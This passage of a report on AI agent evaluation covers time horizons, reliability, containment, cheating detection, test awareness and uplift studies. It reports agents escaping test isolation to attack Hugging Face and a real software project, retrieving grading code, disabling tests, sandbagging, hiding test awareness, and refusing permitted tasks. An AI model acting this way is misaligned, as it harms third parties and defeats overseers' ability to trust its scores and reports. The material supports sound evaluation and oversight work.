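4. It runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, up to a limit on tokens and time.
5. It searches the roughly 1,000 runs for signs of cheating, has several people review the suspicious ones, and checks whether the model had enough tokens.
6. It fits its curve of success against task length and reads off the 50% horizon.

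Testing each model takes at least one or two weeks because the software breaks and some tasks need fixing, although the runs should in theory take about a day.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the project. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knows the code might need much less time.

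In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and horizons now double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

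The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A manager would therefore be wrong to read "27 hours" as most of a week of their team's work, because much of that work has no checkable answer and the team already knows the project.

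### How far to trust the horizons

The speed of progress looks more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's human times, which leave out failed attempts. If three people fail at a task and a fourth finishes it in two hours, METR counts it as a two-hour task, although it is plainly harder than one that all four finish in two hours. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's rough correction for errors in the human times would lower the horizons, so it is unclear whether they are too high or too low overall. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried.

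METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. This possible bias remains untested, and correcting for it could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check, and METR should release it if it can do so without identifying its contractors.

A doubling also represents more progress at some points on the scale than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading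 models passed this range some time ago, so their recent doublings are probably more comparable with one another than with the earlier ones.

METR's old task set gave wide intervals partly because it had few long tasks and partly because the human times for those tasks were more often guessed. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes the guessed times in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Replacing guesses with measured times gets more expensive as tasks get harder, since timing three people on a 30-hour task takes more than two working weeks of skilled labour.

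### Long attacks and system cards

UK AISI's multi-step cyber tests use a few very long tasks, while METR uses many tasks of different lengths. In UK AISI's tests, the agent must move through a whole simulated network, and what it can try at each stage depends on what it gained in the one before. This resembles a real attack more closely than a set of separate puzzles does, and a failed run is still informative if the evaluator records how far the agent got.

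The weakness of UK AISI's published comparison is that it used only two networks. Another 50 runs on the same two would reveal little about a third with different defences. METR's larger collection of tasks supports broader claims about software work, but METR admits that these tasks are much "cleaner" than real jobs. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

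Developers' system cards contain a looser mix of agent tests, from a simulated vending business to the model-training contest that METR ran on Claude Mythos 5.2. The version and date matter when interpreting the contest, because METR tested an early snapshot of the model and made its observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before it published them with the system card. METR thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. A single contest can reveal a jump in ability, but it doesn't produce the curve needed to calculate a horizon.

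### At least once, or every time

Suppose the supplies agent has a 70% chance of getting a particular order right, and that each attempt is independent of the others. Over five attempts:

At least one success: 1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.8%

Five successes: 0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

The first figure is the agent's pass@5, which suits questions about misuse because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. For questions about deployment, the second figure, written pass^5, is more suitable. If the company lets the agent place five such orders a week without review, all five will be correct in about one week out of six. To get all five right in 90% of weeks, the agent would need to place each order correctly about 98% of the time.

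If a failed attack alerts the defenders, the attacker may get only one try, so 70% is the relevant figure. The same is true for a company whose staff check every order before it goes out.

An agent's average success rate over many tasks doesn't determine how often it will succeed at least once in several tries, or on every try. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each try at the mixed tasks, it would succeed at least once in five tries on 66% of all the tasks and five times out of five on 34%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average, but its figures would be 97% and 3%. To tell these agents apart, an evaluator has to run the same tasks several times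 and keep the results for each one.

### The Princeton reliability study

The Princeton researchers who commented on CAISI's draft had tested agents by running every task five times. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* draws on 14 models, more than 500 benchmark runs and twelve metrics. The later conference version, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues' *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and the 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks that other researchers had found free of errors.

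The researchers also disturbed the tests in various ways. They reworded each task five times, made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data that tools returned. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. The twelve metrics fall into four groups:

- consistency, meaning whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task
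- robustness, meaning how well it copes with rewording, faults and changes of format
- predictability, meaning whether its stated confidence matches its results
- safety, meaning how often it breaks the rules of the task and how much harm this would do.

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1% would still score well on average.

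To measure consistency of outcomes, they calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average over tasks. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task on which it succeeds half the time scores 0. The supplies agent, which has a 70% chance of succeeding on each order, would score 0.16. An agent that always succeeds on the same 70% of orders and always fails on the rest would have the same accuracy but score 1.

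Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Agents often failed on repeat attempts at tasks they could solve, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Agents' confidence came to match their overall success rate more closely, but on GAIA they got no better at identifying which tasks they had failed.

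The evidence is enough to show that accuracy is a poor substitute for reliability, but it is weaker on how far reliability lags. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks with one scaffold for each, and relied on a language model to judge rule-breaking. They did not test Claude Fable or GPT-6. Their measure also overstates the consistency of erratic agents, because with only five runs per task, an agent will succeed every time on some tasks by luck. If runs are independent, the supplies agent's 0.16 would be measured as about 0.33 on average, and even an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0.2.

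The Princeton researchers measured consistency directly on a fixed set of tasks, so their result is better evidence than METR's about whether an agent will repeat its successes. METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, which seems to conflict with the Princeton result because it suggests that the tasks agents can do dependably are lengthening as fast as the tasks they can do half the time. But METR notes that the two horizons aren't fully independent, since both come from a single curve with two parameters. When an agent improves on very long tasks, its 80% horizon can fall because the curve flattens.

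### Whether to require repeated runs

In CAISI's draft, evaluators choose the number of trials for each test item by weighing cost against uncertainty. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* asks CAISI to make repeated runs a basic requirement of the protocol and reliability a fifth principle of protocol design. It also asks that evaluators report how much results on each task vary between runs, and that they avoid presenting a single run as proof of a reliable capability.

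The objection to repeated runs is cost. UK AISI's cyber attempts averaged about $10 with large token budgets, so 100 tasks would cost about $1,000 to run once and $5,000 to run five times. If an evaluator only wants to know average accuracy, the money is better spent on new tasks, which narrow the interval more than repeats do, as the chemistry company's figures showed. The Network points out that third-party evaluators are often short of resources, and a strict rule might lead them to test fewer tasks or fewer models.

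A cheaper design would largely address both concerns. The evaluator could run all 100 tasks once, then repeat a random 20 of them four more times to see roughly how erratic the agent is. The 180 runs would cost about $1,800 at UK AISI's average price. Twenty tasks are too few to detect small differences between models, but they are enough to distinguish an agent that keeps failing the same tasks from one that fails at random.

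CAISI could then make the requirement for repeated runs depend on what the evaluator claims. It would apply to an evaluator who says that an agent is ready to issue refunds unattended, but not to one who reports average accuracy for a coding assistant whose user reviews every change. Rabanser and colleagues also hold that the need for reliability grows with autonomy. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the others may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

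### Keeping agents inside the test

An agent with tools can also affect the world outside the test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying more to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores than to steal the answers. OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), adds that five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. California later sued OpenAI over the attack.

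UK AISI also had an incident that month, while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how UK AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate didn't fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

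In October, CAISI, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice on such events. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, so it applies to government evaluators as much as to developers. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions without instruction that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. Cases where an agent obeys instructions planted by an attacker don't count. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident.

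The ten practices are voluntary. Evaluators should give agents only the access they need, run them on single-use infrastructure and restrict communication between them to intended channels. Network access should go through a monitored gateway, where possible with a strict list of permitted destinations. Evaluators should tell the agents what is out of bounds, have a way to stop them quickly, and assume that the agents will frequently find and exploit any misconfiguration. Both people and AI systems should try to defeat these controls in advance. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend drills, severity scores for incidents, a way for outsiders to report problems, and work with independent auditors. After an incident, evaluators should preserve the evidence, shut down the activity, strengthen containment before resuming, coordinate with the affected parties, notify the government and share information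 publicly.

Limits on communication address the problem of the message board at OpenAI, and a list of permitted destinations would probably have kept Mythos 5 away from the real software project. There is less reason to rely on instructions, because the model in UK AISI's replay attacked just as often when it knew the target was a real person. Evaluators should still give clear instructions, because without them nobody can say which actions were prohibited, but they should design the sandbox as if the agent will ignore them.

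Developers also test how agents behave when containment is weak. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). That is a large improvement, but a containment failure is another event that matters even if it happens only once. At a 3.1% rate, an evaluator running 100 independent scenarios of this kind would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure.

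Strict containment makes tests less realistic. A criminal's agent can search the web and download software, so an agent tested without network access may look less dangerous than it is. Evaluators can restore some realism by putting copies of useful websites and software inside the sandbox, though these take work to build and an agent may notice that they are copies. Containment and realism conflict most in tests of dangerous capabilities, where evaluators often remove a model's safeguards to see everything it can do. Those tests should have the tightest limits on network access, even if that makes them somewhat less realistic. The chemistry company's test is much easier to contain. Its mock purchasing system should hold no real supplier passwords or payment details, so that the agent can do no more harm than placing a mock order.

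## Checking results for cheating and test awareness

Suppose the supplies agent gets 70 of 100 orders right, and the company reports 70% ± 9 points. Somebody then reads the transcripts and finds that in eight of the successful runs, the agent had opened a file where the programmer had left the correct orders. In five of the failures, it had worked out which solvent the laboratory needed but refused to buy it because it was flammable. The 70% is calculated correctly, but it doesn't measure how well the agent can restock a laboratory.

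Leaked answers raise a score, as does exploiting the grader, for instance by editing the stock list so that nothing appears to be missing. Refusals lower a score, as does degraded serving, where the provider runs a compressed or badly configured copy of the model. Test awareness can raise or lower a score, since a model may behave unusually well in a test or hide its abilities.

### Cheating in CAISI's own tests

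Hamin and Edelman searched the transcripts of CAISI's past agent tests for cheating, which they define as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. A model can cheat without breaking a rule. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations*, which gives the background to the search, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. The result is just as invalid if an agent finds an answer file by accident as if it searched for one.

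CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how it used language models as reviewers because it had too many transcripts for people to read. Each reviewer received a transcript, its score, the intended solution and a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. The reviewer returned a confidence rating from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averaged the reviewers' ratings, kept cases that averaged 5 or more, and had people check every case of successful cheating.

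| Benchmark | Task | How models cheated | Share of transcripts (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hack a system to find a hidden string, the "flag" | Finding flags and walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug | Looking up the later, corrected code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug | Disabling checks or writing code that only suits the tests | 0.2% |
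| CVE-Bench (CAISI's private version) | Attack a server through one specified flaw | Crashing the server by other means | 4.8% |

On one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server endless random data. The server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success.

These rates are averages over several models, so although most look negligible, they can understate cheating by a single model. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found five cases in which a model disabled checks or wrote test-specific code, all from OpenAI's o4-mini. Across 498 tasks, those five cases may have raised o4-mini's score by a percentage point while leaving the four other models' scores unchanged.

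Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess Cybench flags without solving the challenge, some in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this didn't affect their scores because the scoring system restores those files before grading.

When UK AISI tested newer models in July 2026, it counted attempts to cheat as well as successes. All five models tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic had found that more capable models generally cheated more, but they used versions of benchmarks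 deliberately made impossible to pass without cheating.

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. When UK AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work. UK AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand before it publishes any capability result, and to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated its scores.

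### Closing the loopholes

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that evaluators review transcripts, close loopholes, state clear rules, and agree on what agents may do in each benchmark. CAISI's coding tests now run fully offline. In cyber tests, agents can still install software and visit approved sites, because CAISI had seen them use the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation.

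CAISI also found a problem with its own instructions. It had told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up additional information about the flaw, even though it considered downloading the target's source code reasonable. Such a rule puts models that follow it at a disadvantage. CAISI rewrote the instructions to permit downloading the source code, forbid published exploits, and warn agents that crashing the server without using the specified flaw will count as a failure.

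CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected runs when violations are rare, and automatically marking them as failures when violations are common. The choice changes the supplies agent's score, which is 62% if the company counts the eight tainted orders as failures and 67% (62 out of 92) if it discards them. Neither figure shows how the agent would have done without the answer file, so it would be better to delete the file and repeat those eight orders.

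Shared rules would also make scores easier to compare. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify a preferred setting, so CAISI discovered the difference by reading the other evaluators' published transcripts.

### Seven steps for analysing transcripts

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., April 2026) turned this sort of search into a general procedure. The International Network describes the paper as joint work by UK AISI and CAISI. Twelve of its 20 authors are from UK AISI and one is from CAISI. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI explains that it contributed several practices from its cheating search. For the paper's worked example, the researchers ran each of Cybench's 40 tasks ten times and examined refusals.

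1. Define the purpose. The scores were unexpectedly low, and the researchers wanted to know whether they could trust them.
2. Prepare a database. They removed incomplete runs and put the labels for models, tasks and scores into a standard form.
3. Explore the transcripts. In low-scoring runs, they found agents that called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. Searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" turned up a few cases but missed refusals in other words.
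4. Refine the question. The researchers now asked whether refusals explained the failures, and listed signs to look for, including drifting off into unrelated activity.
5. Develop a scanner, meaning an automated method for detecting a pattern. Theirs was a language model that sorted whole transcripts into four classes: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without openly refusing) and critical refusal (it never tries). At first the scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so they clarified its prompt.
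6. Validate the scanner against labels from people.
7. Use the results, for example by rerunning the tasks that agents refused.

The second step matters because even a perfect scanner can only find cheating in the transcripts it is given. When Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during cyber tests, it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. A first pass checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts.

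For validation, the evaluator has people label a sample of transcripts and compares their labels with the scanner's. Suppose 40 of 400 transcripts contain refusals, and the scanner flags 42, of which 38 are real. Its precision is 38 ÷ 42, or 90%, and its recall is 38 ÷ 40, or 95%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) ≈ 0.93

Plain accuracy would be less informative, because a scanner that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate.

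Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 samples for detecting refusals, and 99.0% accuracy in choosing among the four classes. They name GPT-5 as the scanner they validated but attribute the scores to Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model produced them. A researcher on the project supplied the labels. After seeing the scanner's mistakes, the team broadened the definition of an indirect refusal and checked the new version against the same labels. The second check was therefore partly a test on tuning data, which elicitation guidance warns against.

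Cheating is harder to scan for because successful cases are rare. Suppose 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain it, and a scanner catches 95% of real cases while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 28 or 29 real cases and about 100 false alarms, so people have to check what it flags, and they also need to read some of the transcripts it didn't flag. If they read 300 of those and find no cheating, the true rate among unflagged transcripts could still be as high as 1%, or nearly 100 missed cases. Because checks like these can miss cases, CAISI was right to call its figures lower bounds.

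### The case for making transcript analysis standard

The following month, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including four of the same researchers, went further in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). They argue that pass-or-fail scores can't support the decisions people base on them. A buyer who sees a high score infers that the agent has the tested ability, that this ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will be safe to use. Any of these inferences can be wrong, and the buyer couldn't tell from the score.

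Their examples include both underestimates and overestimates. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks used by METR, caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On SWE-bench, the projects' maintainers would not have merged half of the passing solutions.

Their own case study covers 13 models on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They began with tasks that almost no agent passed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine where the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, eight with ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight with database or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised the average pass^5 (success in all five runs) from 20.8% to 40.0%.

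Removing the faulty half of the benchmark raised the success rate from 20.8% of 50 tasks to 40% of 25, but the agents reliably solved about ten tasks in both cases. Nearly all the faulty tasks had counted as failures. Some of the rise may come from starting the search for faults with failed tasks, because such a search is less likely to find tasks that agents passed thanks to a wrong answer key.

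The transcripts also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses for something the airline's policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were roughly equal.

Evaluators should build better benchmarks, but that isn't a reason to stop reading transcripts. Transcripts are a good way to find out what needs fixing, and Kirgis and colleagues add that nobody can foresee every shortcut. A shortcut that works in a benchmark also shouldn't automatically count as a success, even though an agent that finds clever shortcuts at work is useful. A benchmark is supposed to predict what happens elsewhere, and no real supplier keeps a file of the laboratory's correct orders.

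Cost is a more serious objection, because language models have to read very long transcripts and the money might buy more test tasks instead. The models also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task. This is convincing for refusals and downloaded answers, but less so for subtle deception.

They also expect developers and benchmark creators to resist releasing transcripts, because published transcripts can expose future models to the questions and solutions, and can reveal users' personal data or trade secrets such as details of a company's scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues propose anonymising transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access. CAISI suggests sharing a representative subset and keeping the other tasks secret.

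Those measures deal reasonably well with contamination and privacy. Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because a developer can still withhold the most useful part of the record. UK AISI, for example, left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it lacked full access to their reasoning. None of the three objections is a reason for evaluators to skip reading their own transcripts.

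### Scores that are too low

In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, UK AISI researchers Wynne and Ududec (2025) describe how profiling agents' activity helped them guard against problems that would undermine their claims about capability. Kirgis and colleagues adopt the paper's distinction between two kinds of refusal, both of which a grader records as failures: hard refusals, where the model openly declines, and soft refusals, where it stops engaging without explanation.

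A model may also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. In one case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty and concluded, "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly." In another, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its score gave no sign that it had considered it. When the reasoning is missing or doesn't mention underperforming, evaluators must rely on indirect signs. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading the transcripts of models that fail easy tasks but solve much harder ones.

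Serving problems such as compression, faulty software or wrongly formatted input leave even less trace in a transcript, because the model only seems less able. The International Network advises evaluators to run their exploratory questions first and compare the results with the developer's scores or other published scores.

An exploratory set of five questions will catch a model that produces gibberish but is too small to reveal much else. A model that is working properly and has 75% accuracy would get three or fewer of the five right more than a third of the time. An evaluator who suspects a problem should rerun at least a hundred questions from a public benchmark, using the developer's settings as far as they are known.

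### When a model recognises the test

Tests often contain clues that they are tests. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers noticed this only later. Evaluators can remove such clues once they know about them, but models may detect subtler ones.

The International Network addresses test awareness at the debugging stage, which corresponds to practice 2.4 of NIST AI 800-2. If a model states that it may be in a test, the Network wants evaluators to report this alongside the results and discuss how it might affect their validity. The Network warns that a model may recognise a test without stating so, and calls measuring this unstated awareness an open area of research.

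UK AISI tries to measure test awareness directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. The researchers looked for sabotage of safety research and studied the models' tendency and ability to distinguish tests from real use. UK AISI also built a simulation of a coding agent on top of Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool. Its version made models much less likely to consider that they might be in a test. UK AISI then ran the simulation on summaries of its staff's real tasks and checked whether models could distinguish the resulting transcripts from those of actual use. Because the tasks matched, a model would mostly have to tell them apart by noticing something artificial in the simulation.

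According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research tested two early versions of the model in January and cited the model's strong test awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess alignment. Apollo declined to give a verdict, which was more useful than publishing a good score that nobody could interpret.

In its June system card, Anthropic called the rates of test awareness in Mythos 5 significant and noted that the model didn't always voice this awareness. The card for Mythos 5.2 goes further, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that test awareness is connected to a concrete choice the model made.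 Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema complains that the card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 43%, because UK AISI counted cases where the model considered the possibility, while Anthropic counted cases where awareness was linked to a choice.

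A rate of 96% makes good behaviour in those tests weak evidence. If an evaluator runs 100 scenarios and the model never misbehaves, the results taken at face value suggest with 95% confidence that it would misbehave in fewer than about 3% of such scenarios. If the evaluator trusts only the four runs in which the model voiced no suspicion of being tested, that limit rises to about 53%.

The 96% alone doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use, because we would also need to know how often it raises the same suspicion during ordinary work. If it did so 90% of the time, the suspicion would barely distinguish tests from ordinary work, but if it did so 2% of the time, the suspicion would be an effective way of detecting tests. The figure also doesn't show that the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or that the model was unaware in the other 4% of cases.

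A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also be wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. This seems right, since the same mistaken belief could lead it to harm real people.

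Improvements are harder to interpret. UK AISI reported in October that, in its replays of that incident, newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, describes a similar result from a year earlier, in which training greatly reduced scheming but part of the improvement reflected test awareness.

Evaluators could measure the effect of test awareness by running the same scenarios with and without obvious signs of a test and comparing how often the model misbehaves. A small difference would make a high rate of awareness much less worrying. Developers should avoid training models to stop mentioning tests, because the reported rate of awareness would fall even if the models still recognised just as many tests.

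## Evaluations that are not automated benchmarks

A government can only partly determine from a benchmark whether a new model could help someone make a chemical weapon. A high score shows that the model knows a lot of chemistry, but not whether a person with the model would get further than a person with a search engine, how much work it would take to bypass the model's safeguards, or what the model might do unprompted if it ran as an agent.

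NIST AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks. The International Network's guide, which builds on it, has a similar scope and leaves out uplift studies, safeguard tests, propensity tests and assessments by subject experts. It suggests that evaluators combine automated tests with these other methods in a "layered" approach, but US guidance covers only some of the layers.

| Method | Question it answers | CAISI guidance in early December 2026 |
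|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | How well does the model do the tasks? | NIST AI 800-2, initial draft |
| Uplift study | How much better do people do with the model? | NIST SP 2400-801, initial draft |
| Safeguard test | How much effort does it take to get past the protections? | No dedicated document; NIST has a draft vocabulary of attacks |
| Behaviour test | What does the model tend to do when it has the chance? | No dedicated document |

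### How an uplift study works

Suppose the chemistry company wants to know whether a language model would help its trainees purify a dye. It recruits 110 of them and assigns 55 at random to work with the model and the internet. The other 55, the control group, get only the internet. Random assignment tends to spread talent and experience evenly between the groups, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. After a week, graders check the samples without knowing which trainees had the model. They find that 11 trainees in the control group succeeded (20%), compared with 19 in the group with the model (35%), so the measured uplift is about 15 percentage points.

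The 95% interval for that uplift runs from about −2 to 31 points, so the company can't rule out that the model didn't help. Even if the true success rates were 20% and 35%, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference less than half the time. The company would need about 270 trainees for an 80% chance of finding one.

Many real studies are no bigger. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Six focused on biology, and seven looked at whether a model could help an attacker in the worst case.

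METR (2026), in its lessons from a trial of AI help in biology, gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that future trials might find. A study of median size could easily miss an effect that large, so "no significant uplift" from such a study is weak reassurance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared people using ChatGPT o1 and the internet with people using the internet alone on a complex laboratory procedure, but this pilot was too small to give a statistically significant result. Watching people use the model still helped the researchers identify points where controls might limit malicious use.

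The choice of task can matter as much as the number of participants. In a trial reported in early 2026, novices with language models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as the control group. They also beat human experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. A laboratory trial discussed alongside it had much less striking results. Both findings can be true, because someone can answer a question correctly and still fail at the lab work. But an official who saw only the first trial would be far more alarmed than one who saw only the second.

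An uplift figure is also hard to interpret without the scores behind it. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 30% to 90% both triple the success rate, but only the second would give a novice a good chance of succeeding. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together in their system cards, with uplift ratios and confidence intervals. The AI-alone score is easy to overlook, but it can show that people are using the model poorly. If a model alone completes 50% of some planning tasks and people using it complete only 35%, they may do much better once they learn to use it.

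### Problems for the US draft to solve

CAISI is accepting comments on its draft on this method, NIST SP 2400-801, until 22 February 2027. NIST had earlier listed related open questions, including how to measure AI-driven productivity and how to set baselines for people working with AI. Commenters can judge the draft by how well it deals with the problems that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described.

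Choosing the control condition is one of the hardest parts of designing an uplift study. Some studies give the control group a search engine, while others give it specialist software or access to human experts, and each choice produces a different uplift. One interviewee pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so researchers have to specify which older tool the model is replacing. Two studies of the same model could report uplifts of 5 and 20 points because one control group had an expert to consult.

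People in the control group may also cheat, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug on their own. If a fifth of the control group secretly used a model and benefited as much as the treatment group, the study would measure a true uplift of 15 points as 12. Paskov and colleagues collected several remedies, such as restricted laptops, blocked websites, and an "amnesty" after the study that lets participants admit to breaking the rules without penalty. An amnesty takes little effort and is probably worth including in every study, since researchers can then exclude the affected data.

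The model can also change during the study. One interviewee saw many more refusals from what was nominally the same model and could no longer access the earlier version. If an update reaches all participants at the same point in their work, the comparison between the groups may still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some participants finish before the update and others start after it, they have received different treatments. Researchers want developers to guarantee a fixed version throughout a study. CAISI is well placed to help because it already makes voluntary agreements with developers.

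Researchers cannot recruit a representative sample of terrorists, so their participants are students or professionals, whose motives and patience are different. Participants' skill with AI also matters. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much it would help someone with that experience, but a trial that gives novices a week with the model mostly measures how much it helps beginners.

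Participants also know whether they have a model, and those who do may try harder because they expect it to help. Blinding the graders, as the chemistry company did, removes bias in the grading but doesn't change participants' expectations. A study can test only a few routes to a goal, and a model that doesn't help with one way of making a toxin may still help with another.

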